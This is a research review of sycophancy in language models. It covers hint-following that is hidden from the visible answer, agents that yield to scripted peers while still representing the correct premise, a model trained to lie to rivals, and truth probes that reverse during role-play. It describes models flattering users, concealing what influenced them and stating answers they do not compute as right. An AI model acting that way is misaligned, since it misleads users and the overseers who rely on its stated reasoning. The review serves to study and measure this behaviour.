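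These rates depend a good deal on the scoring method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For authority hints, some of the methods hardly agreed more often than chance would predict.

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), took 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint and searched the hidden reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

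| Where the words appeared | All hints (%) | Authority hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4 | 58.8 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 | 38.7 |
| Visible answer only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 11.8 | 2.4 |

Someone who read only the visible answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of all cases. Models differed widely here too. Words about the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

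For authority hints, words such as "professor" appeared in the reasoning in about 97 per cent of cases, but the earlier study found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in only 53.9 per cent. Different scoring methods explain some of the gap. A model's reasoning can also mention the professor but give only other grounds for choosing option B. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not.

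If a model's hidden reasoning contains both the conclusion that Australia's capital is Canberra and a remark that the user wants to hear Sydney, we have good evidence that both considerations were available when the model wrote its reply. We can't conclude from reasoning that contains only arguments for Sydney that those arguments persuaded the model, because the user's insistence may have produced both the arguments and the answer.

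### Writing down a first opinion

The student remembers what she thought before her friend spoke, but a model has no such memory unless the earlier opinion is in its context. Providers don't always keep hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In October 2026, Bui tested a written substitute for this memory in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*.

Before an agent reads the user's reaction to its work, it privately lists its main claims, with the evidence for each and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then reads the reaction with the list in view. If its confidence in a claim was at least 0.5, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking what went wrong, and to a specific complaint by checking the point and changing the work only if it finds an error. If its confidence was lower, it fixes the claim once the user has said specifically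 what is wrong with it.

Bui tried this on 20 reports and calculations with each of five Gemini models. The user wrongly criticized 15 good drafts and pointed out a real flaw in each of the other five.

| Method | Good drafts spoiled (%) | Flawed drafts fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 54.7 | 96 |
| List written after reading the criticism | 45.3 | 96 |
| List without confidence figures | 42.7 | 92 |
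| Full list written before the criticism | 12.0 | 92 |

The timing matters because the agent's list depends on what is in the context when it writes. If B is the list and u is the user's criticism, the agent draws B from p(B | x, c; θ) when it writes before the criticism, and from p(B | x, c, u; θ) when it writes afterwards. In the second case, the criticism has already influenced the record that is supposed to protect against it. Criticism also affects an agent's confidence. When Bui had agents review computer code, a bare complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong.

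In that code review, agents without a list reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct judgments after a bare complaint, compared with 0.02 per cent for agents with the list and the rule. Neither the list nor the rule was enough alone. On simple multiple-choice questions, an instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence removed nearly all the mistaken reversals. Telling the agents to be stubborn worked less well on hard academic questions, because they then also rejected more of the valid hints.

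Deutsch and Gerard's subjects also yielded much less after writing down their own judgment, but they remembered that judgment as well as having it on paper. The agent has only the list, so any mistakes in it carry over. In a set of financial tasks, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and sticking to it made them less accurate. In longer coding sessions, agents sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later list as if they had verified it. Bui tested only Gemini models, and the complaints came from simulated users and were usually brief.

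The list could also help researchers measure yielding, since it records the model's opinion and confidence just before the pushback. For that purpose, they should keep the list out of the model's later context, because a model that can see its first opinion is more likely to stand by it.

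## Premises the model computes but does not state

Hidden reasoning and off-the-record replies are text that a model writes, but the network also computes much that never becomes text. Just before a chatbot writes "Sydney", its activations might also represent Canberra, and nobody in the conversation would know. Researchers who have the weights can look for such a representation as the model answers, with the pushback still in the context.

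The only privacy a single forward pass allows is computing something without stating it. A model can therefore compute one answer and write another, but it can't keep an arbitrary secret word in Hangman this way.

### Turning activations into words

A model's network is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token in the context it holds a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it:

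hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Aₗ + Mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream at layer l. Aₗ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens in the context. Mₗ comes from the MLP, a block that transforms the numbers at one token on its own. After the last layer, L, the software multiplies the list by a fixed matrix W and gets a raw score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · norm(h_L)

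The simplest way to read a middle layer is to apply the model's last step early and compute W · norm(hₗ), where norm is a rescaling. This method, the logit lens, shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. It works well near the end of the network and less well earlier, where the same information can have a different format.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this with the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change in hₗ alters the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This average of ∂h_L/∂hₗ is the matrix Jₗ. The lens then computes W · norm(Jₗhₗ), and the highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

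One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

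The lens can identify only concepts that have a token of their own, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is most informative in Sonnet 4.5 between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the network's depth. A word can also appear in the lens's output without affecting the answer. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, but when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

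### Looking for the right answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a belief in a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed no preference between the right option and the user's in the first ten layers, and the user's option pulled ahead at about layer 19. With the user's opinion in the context, the right option never gained a strong lead at any layer, which gives little support to the title's suggestion that the model has the right answer and then discards it.

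Wang and colleagues also used activation patching, copying activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it. This cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and copying in the other direction induced agreement. They patched layer 32, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result is little evidence of where the change begins.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) patched the same model at every layer. They gave it 400 questions that it answers confidently and correctly alone, along with three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. It yielded on 75.8 per cent of the questions. Patching at layer 18 or later restored 96 per cent of the right answer's lost probability, so nearly all of the arguments' effect had occurred by that layer. Models without any chat training yielded at least as often as chat-trained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, which makes it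 unlikely that training to please users is the main cause.

Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast their middle layers with the late layers in the work by Wang and colleagues. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the wrong answer took the lead at layer 17 in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, only two layers earlier than Wang and colleagues found in the same network.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, also found a turning point at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, but they concluded that the model erases the right answer. They added a wrong hint to medical questions and attributed it to people from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The physician's hint did the most harm. Using activations from questions without a hint, they had trained probes to read the letter of the right answer. On questions where the physician's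 hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent in the late layers. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the probes must have been picking up the hinted letter.

Calling this erasure is a problem because the probe may have learned only to predict the model's upcoming reply. When a model answers correctly, the right letter is also the letter it is about to give. Such a probe's accuracy would collapse whenever the model gave another answer, whatever else the activations contained. An example from Joswin and colleagues also suggests that the knowledge was not erased. When asked about the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2-9B worked out in writing that bicarbonate would be low, both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed bicarbonate as high, so it had kept the knowledge that led to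 the right answer and changed only the letter.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register a user's error even as they agree with it. In twelve open-weight models, a small set of attention heads responded to false statements both when the model judged them in isolation and when a user asserted them. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed. This shows that the heads help the model resist false claims, but not that they were signalling an error when the model agreed, because Pandey averaged over all prompts with a mistaken user, and the intact model resisted most of those.

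Ni and Zou also began with the answer, but dropped that approach after a control experiment. They ordered agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own choice, so the stated letter was known to differ from the preferred one. The lens ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Since the method missed a difference that the researchers had created, it couldn't show whether a yielding agent had changed its mind.

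### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou therefore looked for something the agent has to work out but never has to say. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model needs to find that the country is Spain and then that Spain's capital is Madrid. "Spain" is a premise of the answer, and nobody in the conversation mentions it. Other questions led, for example, from a person through a birthplace to a country. The researchers used only facts for which a model got each step and the whole statement right, between 3 and 9 per cent of a large collection. Each test then had three steps:

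1. The agent completes the statement alone. Only agents that answer correctly go on.

2. Three scripted peers, in the role of Asch's confederates, all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. It is the right answer to another question, so it has a premise of its own, Italy.

3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. The prompt stops just before the new answer, and the researchers apply the Jacobian lens at that point.

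They checked whether the original premise was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtracted the same figure for a control, a comparable entity that had no part in the conversation:

reading = share(premise in top 100) − share(control in top 100)

A reading of 0 means the premise appeared no more often than the control. For each model, the researchers chose the layers and question types using separate practice questions. They registered these choices and their hypotheses before collecting any test data.

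In a second set of tests, the agent's first answer was replaced with "(answer submitted)". The table shows how often agents yielded and the average reading among those that did.

| Model | Yielded, first answer visible (%) | Reading | Yielded, first answer hidden (%) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
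| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

In three models, agents that yielded while the first answer was visible still represented the premise of the answer they had just abandoned. Llama's value of 0.03 is statistically above zero but negligible. The logit lens gave at most 0.06 on the same activations, although it also ranked the premise above the control when the cut-off at 100 was removed.

Qwen3.5-4B's 0.85 comes from only 54 agents, because few yielded. The researchers also could not use the same rule for choosing layers in every model, so small differences between rows mean little. The premise was seldom prominent. When only the top 10 tokens were counted, the reading fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. Yielding also weakened the reading in every model. Compared with its value on the same questions when the peers agreed with the agent, the reading in agents that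 yielded was 89 per cent as high in Qwen3.5-4B, 52 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, 28 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama.

The premise behind the peers' answer also appeared, with readings of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. Ni and Zou treat the reading as an association with the peers' answer, not as evidence that the agents had worked out why their peers might be right, because most of the peers' answers fit many possible premises. A country, for example, contains many birthplaces. On the capital-city questions the answer does determine the premise, but in three of the models no agent yielded on those questions.

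### What a reading can and cannot show

The network can compute the premise from the question each time, without seeing its own first answer. The premise persisted in tests where that answer was hidden. It also appeared in agents that had never given a first answer, with readings from 0.21 in Gemma to 0.50 in Qwen3.5-4B. When the first answer is visible, it may also help an agent keep the premise, because "Madrid" suggests Spain.

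That also weakens the case for calling the agents dissenters. The question about the Sagrada Familia stays in the context and can lead the network to compute "Spain" whether or not the peers have influenced its answer. In these tests, the peers disputed the answer and said nothing about the premise. A student whose friends had convinced her that Rome was the capital of Spain would still think of Spain when she answered.

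A reading near zero is even harder to interpret. Ni and Zou had a coordinator tell agents to state a wrong answer, whatever they believed. Nearly all of them complied, so the order is known to be why they answered wrongly. Yet the reading was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the same models answered alone. An agent that is told what to answer doesn't need to work out where the Sagrada Familia is. Llama's reading of 0.03 under peer pressure is therefore not evidence that its peers persuaded it.

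The researchers also tested whether the premise could still lead to the original answer. They took agents that had yielded and pushed their activations towards it:

h → h + α‖h‖d

where d is the lens's direction for "Spain", ‖h‖ is the size of the activations and α sets the strength. They then checked how often the first token of the original answer became the most likely one.

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
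|---|---|---|
| Original premise | 41 | 19 |
| Control entity | 8 | 9 |
| Random | 6 | 5 |

In Gemma, adding the premise's direction restored the original answer at most 4 per cent of the time, no better than the control, and in Llama it never did. Adding the direction for the original answer worked in 66 to 98 per cent of cases, so the method can change the answer in all four models. The Qwen result suggests that the step from Spain to Madrid still works in an agent that has just said Rome. This is tentative because the researchers picked the best strength afterwards and the margins of error for Qwen3.6-27B's premise and control touch. The failure in Gemma isn't decisive either, because adding a direction at one token and one layer may miss how the model uses the premise.

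Ni and Zou write that the yielding Qwen agents look like cases of what Kelman calls public compliance without private acceptance. They do not claim this for Gemma or Llama. They use "silent dissent" to mean only that an agent represents a premise, which they say does not show that the agent believes it. That caution is right even for the Qwen models, because an agent can represent a usable step towards the original answer without holding a view about that answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) introduces a more dramatic term, schizognosis, for cases where a model computes a truth in its middle layers but suppresses or ignores it in the output. The same caution applies there, since a network can compute something without relying on it.

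If yielding agents still represented better answers than they stated, a group could do better by counting the answers its members represent instead of the ones they state. Ni and Zou tried this in free debates between three copies of the same model. In the first round after the agents had seen each other's answers, the most common stated answer was right 76 per cent of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 71 per cent for the answer that the activations favoured. Stated answers did at least as well in the other three models. In later rounds, the activations did better only in Qwen3.6-27B, where many agents had switched to answers that none of their peers had given.

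### A direction that marks yielding

Other researchers have looked for a sign of yielding itself, one that would look the same whatever the question. The usual candidate is a direction in the residual stream. For each question on which a model sometimes yields and sometimes holds, they take the difference between its average activations in the two cases, and then they average over questions:

d = mean over questions of (h before yielding − h before holding)

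A new case scores higher the further its activations lie along d. The quality of the direction is the probability that a randomly chosen case of yielding scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Aamir and Bin Adil tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026). The models answered trivia questions, and a user then doubted the answer, claimed expertise, expressed distress or said that everyone else disagreed. Both models abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in just over 40 per cent of cases. An early trial with 52 cases seemed to find a good direction, with a score of 0.81, but the score was 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting. With so many numbers in each activation and so few cases, the method can find a direction that separates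 almost any two groups.

With more data, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, well below the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with pushback from those without it, so it can find a direction where one exists. As Aamir and Bin Adil point out, the failure doesn't rule out an internal representation of yielding. The representation might involve several directions or be visible at another point in the network.

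In November, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) extended the search to eight models. No model below 7 billion parameters reached the threshold, but all three larger ones did, with scores of 0.778 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.720 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.710 for Llama-3.1-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil then tested whether the direction had any effect by removing it from the residual stream at every layer.

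| Model | Score of the direction | Change in yielding after removal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B changed measurably. Its rate of yielding fell from 17.8 per cent to 13.0 per cent, so nearly three quarters of its yielding remained. The small Qwen model's direction had scored better than chance but made no detectable difference, so a direction can help predict yielding even when the model does not depend on it.

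Part of the signal may also come from the user's words. Each question received each kind of pushback once, so when the model yielded in one case and held its answer in another on the same question, the two cases always followed different messages. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the activity of more than half of the attention heads already seemed to differ between the two cases, before the network could have worked out what to answer. To check this, the researchers fitted a separate direction for each kind of pushback. These directions were all partly aligned, which suggests that wording doesn't explain all of the signal.

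Different social pressures may not share a single direction in a model's activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that flattery and group agreement shift activations along different directions, so a direction fitted on a mixture of pressures could miss much of what each one does. Noël's weight-editing experiments in *Belief Without Justification* suggest a much simpler structure. Weakening the dominant direction of one MLP weight matrix reduced agreement with users' false beliefs by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models. The edit failed in the eleventh, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the tendency to comply was spread more widely.

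Even a strong direction of this kind would only mark that a model is about to replace its answer, which also happens when a model follows a user's working and corrects its answer for 17 × 24 to 408. To learn whether the direction marks compliance in particular, researchers would have to check that it stays inactive when the user is right and gives a good reason.

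## Truth probes that shift with the conversation

Researchers hope that a truth probe, which scores statements from a model's activations, shows what the model takes to be true even when it says something else. If a chatbot has just told an insistent user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a researcher could run the probe on "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A high score would suggest that the chatbot was only complying with the user. The probe scores the disputed claim itself, whereas Ni and Zou looked for an unstated premise behind it.

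### How a truth probe works

The researcher starts with a set of true and false statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". The model reads each one, and the researcher saves the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best separates the two groups:

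φ = w · h + b

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ))

Here h is the list of activations, w has one coefficient for each activation, and b is a constant. The coefficients define a "truth direction" in the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used to fit it, preferably about other subjects. The usual measure is AUROC, which Aamir and Bin Adil also used for their yielding direction. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

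A probe can score claims that the model would never make, because the model only has to read them. But the regression will use any feature that separates true statements from false ones. In ordinary data, true statements are also the ones a well-trained assistant would make, so a probe may learn to detect what the model is supposed to say rather than what is true.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game that separates the two. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be reading either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's two scores must add up to one:

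AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted on ally trials then scored 0.006 at reading the true bit, almost perfectly backwards. Another probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still readable, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt that stated it. A truth probe can therefore fall far below chance even when the truth is still readable from the activations. The probe results that Joswin and colleagues took as evidence of erasure are ambiguous in the same way.

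*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in many published probes. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The researchers compared how the probes scored "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score "[11]" as more truthful, and the exception did badly on other tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the prompt demanded a false answer, with each answer labelled by whether it was factually correct. The new probe made no mistakes on the bracket test.

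Other work also suggests that truth directions are less general than their name implies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent directions only in more capable models, and warns that the probes may measure something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction that the regression found.

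### Conversations that reverse the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a truth probe as a chat goes on. They used yes/no questions, mostly with Gemma 3 27B. After each question, they put "Yes" in the model's turn in one run and "No" in another, and read the activations at that word. This gave them a score for each answer, including the one the model would not have chosen.

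Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a probe on questions with no preceding conversation. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a couple of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. They suspected that the probe was tracking the behaviour the model represented as correct, so they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the fitting data, still labelled with the factually correct answers, and used the resulting probe for the main experiments.

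Their measure is the margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, true answer) − φ(qᵢ, false answer)]

For example, the true answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" is no. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 (invented figures), the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the false answers score higher overall than the true ones. Raising or lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

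The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, a model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right.

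| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The probe's results on general facts stayed stable, so the length of the conversation can't have made the probe fail entirely. Gemma 3 4B showed little change, while the 12B model behaved much like the 27B model.

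Gemma had written neither conversation, and a different model had drafted the chakra one as a script. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the reading reversed in much the same way. We would expect this of a stateless model, which receives its earlier replies only as text.

Three further tests suggest that the role the model plays affects the reading more than exposure to a claim does. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the reading went back and forth as Gemma took each side. The reading hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious, but much less than after the conversations. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin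 for chakra questions partly recovered but did not rise above zero.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they decline to call this a change of belief. The argument supports their conclusion, because a speaker who had been persuaded would not change sides with every message. The stories are weaker evidence because they present their claims as invented, so a reader who judged everything on its merits would not have been persuaded by them either.

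A mechanism found in a much simpler network could explain this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained a one-layer network on pairs of statements that were both true or both unreliable. The network developed a truth direction and used the truth of the first statement to adjust its confidence in the second. A large model could likewise assign a higher probability to false claims from a speaker who has already made some. But that mechanism alone would also have changed the probe's results on general facts, so in Gemma the adjustment would have to depend on the topic.

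Earlier studies also found that context affects truth probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) showed that preceding sentences change a probe's output for a statement, often even when they are irrelevant to its truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), relevant context usually changed the representation of truth more than random context did, which fits the difference between the chakra questions and the general ones.

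### Personas that barely move the reading

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) emphasized a different point. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B speak as 15 historical characters, ten real people such as Charles Darwin and five types such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

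They created the characters in four ways. The first was a prompt describing the person's era, voice and limits of knowledge. The second was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the context. The third was light fine-tuning on 300 replies written in character. The fourth was a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which also trained the model to prefer replies that fitted a written description of the character and to describe itself as that person.

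Sturgeon and colleagues added a comparison with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For models trained on harmful medical advice, they scored false statements on many subjects, including denials of historical atrocities.

They put each statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token. They then rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The table shows how far training moved the relevant false statements up this scale, and how often Llama stood by a false claim when a user replied that many experts disagreed. (This challenge comes from the belief-depth tests that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts.)

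| Training | Shift in Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in Qwen 3 8B | False claims Llama defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56 |

The lightly trained models played their characters well. Llama answered questions about identity, such as the character's name and birthplace, in character 98 per cent of the time. Yet the probe scores for the false beliefs of the character's era hardly moved towards "true". Those beliefs already scored about 0.38 on Llama's scale before any training, so the probe was probably measuring some plausibility along with truth.

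Prompts and examples in the context also produced little movement towards the truth. They lowered the scores of most statements, but consistently lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. With the prompt, this difference appeared in all 15 characters. Even a description of a character can therefore shift the reading slightly in favour of that character's beliefs.

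The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The emergent misalignment figures come from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while ordinary factual falsehoods hardly moved in Llama. Each character training figure is the rise for the character's own false beliefs minus the rise for matched falsehoods. Llama's character training figure comes from an earlier layer, and the difference in a later layer was 0.20.

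That later figure also depends on which probe the researchers used. Training can rotate the truth direction, so they fitted a new probe for each trained model. With the original probe, the 0.20 fell to 0.04, although recalibrating its scale restored the effect. The shift from emergent misalignment was more robust, and on denials of atrocities it was larger with the original probe (0.48) than with the new one (0.29).

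Character training is the clearest case of a persona changing more than what the model says. It lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the character's era had rejected, and Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Probe scores were also somewhat related to behaviour in the lightly trained models, which defended about 7 per cent of claims with fairly low scores and 27 per cent of those with fairly high ones. The correlation was only 0.21, so a single score is a poor guide to whether the model will give way.

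### Whether the two results conflict

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect a probe.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What sets up the role | a conversation about the disputed topic | a description, biographical examples or training |
| Where the claim appears | yes or no in the model's turn | a statement in the user's turn |
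| Token read | the answer itself | the end of the statement |
| Topics | the model's consciousness, chakras | outdated beliefs about the world |
| Data for the probe | questions, with and without opposite day | plain statements without chat formatting |
| Measure | true answers compared with false ones | movement of false statements towards the truth |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving their statements into the model's turn made no significant difference. This is evidence against the choice of turn as an explanation, which seemed plausible because a "Yes" in the model's turn is the character's own answer, while a statement in the user's turn is only something the user has said.

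The experiment by von Klinski and colleagues narrows the possibilities further because it includes Gemma 3 27B, the model that changed so much in the conversations. They gave it one-line prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. After each prompt, they put a true answer and the character's false answer into the model's turn. Their new probe still ranked the true answer higher 90 per cent of the time. It did worst, at 69 per cent, with a wizard from the Harry Potter books, whose beliefs belong to a fictional world that the training text describes in detail.

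So neither the model nor the turn alone can explain the difference, and a persona doesn't always reverse the reading. The difference most likely comes from what preceded the question. In the chakra conversation, the model's side had already made claims about chakras over several turns, whereas a prompt saying that the model is Darwin gives it a voice and an era without arguing for the aether. The topic may also matter. A question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is about whoever is speaking, so "yes" is the right answer for the character if the model is playing a conscious machine.

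Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using the same model and fixed probes for claims about both the aether and chakras. They would test each claim separately after three contexts: a prompt that only describes the character, a conversation in character about something else, and an equally long conversation in which the character argues for the claim. In each context, they would score the claim and its true counterpart in both the user's turn and the model's.

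If both kinds of claim reversed only after the character had argued for them, the two papers would be compatible, and the model's earlier assertions would be the cause. If the reversal appeared only in the model's turn, the probe's reading would depend on who is speaking. If only the chakra claims reversed, the topic would be the better explanation. If one paper's probe reversed and the other's did not on the same activations, much of the disagreement would come from the probes.

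A fourth context should contain ordinary pushback, since neither paper tested it. A chatbot that has given in and said "Sydney" resembles the chakra case in that the false claim is now in its own turn. But the exchange is short and doesn't set up a new character, and the capital of Australia is the kind of general fact that stayed stable in Gemma.

### When the probe moves with the answer

Suppose a researcher runs this test, and the probe scores "Sydney" higher than "Canberra" after the pushback. Three different explanations could fit that score. The model may have accepted the claim for as long as the conversation stays in its context. It may instead be playing someone who agrees with the user, in which case the score should change back when the model is asked to argue the other side. Or the probe may no longer measure truth in this context, even though the model still represents it.

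Fitting a new probe at the end of the conversation would help test the last possibility. If the new probe ranked true answers above false ones on questions it had not seen, the information would still be there in another form. But new probes can mislead too. With one of Jayabahu's prompts, a probe refitted on ally trials scored 0.080 on the rival trials, while one carried over from a different prompt scored 0.986. Both had scored perfectly on new ally trials, so the usual check would not have shown which to trust. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

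Researchers could also look for a probe whose scores don't change with the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues aim for something like this, since they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. Such a probe would help catch falsehoods, whatever character the model is playing. But it would still score "Canberra" as true whether the user had persuaded the model or only pressured it into agreeing. As a test of acceptance, it would have the same flaw as asking the question again in a fresh conversation.

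## Whether the change follows the evidence

A researcher can study what makes a model's answer change without settling what the model privately accepts. If the answer changes when a user shows their reasoning but not when the user merely insists, the change follows the evidence. The researcher only has to vary the message or the question and compare the answers over many conversations. This works even if the model keeps no memory, can't be questioned in private and has activations the researcher can't see. Researchers have compared the effects of evidence and bare pressure, firmly and loosely held answers, and what a model says with what it then does.

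### Evidence against bare pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two kinds of message. A pressure message disputes the model's answer without adding information. In their experiment the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" An evidence message adds something that bears on the question, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Each kind of message has its own rate:

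unsupported yielding = right answers that turn wrong after pressure / all answers that were right at first

rational updating = wrong answers that turn right after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

A good model scores low on the first and high on the second. The table gives averages over four sets of questions. The last column shows the results when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

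| Model | Unsupported yielding (%) | Rational updating, reference note (%) | Rational updating, user's opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The evidence worked less well when it came as the user's opinion, which is odd if these models yield mainly to please the user.

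Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's unsupported yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its rational updating fell by 53.7 points with reference notes and 48.9 with the user's version. The model had become less likely to change its answer for good reasons as well as bad ones. The training reduced unsupported yielding in three of the models on all four sets of questions. In nine of those twelve cases, at least one rate of rational updating also fell, though sometimes by only a point or two. Qwen3-8B, which had seldom yielded before the training, yielded more after it.

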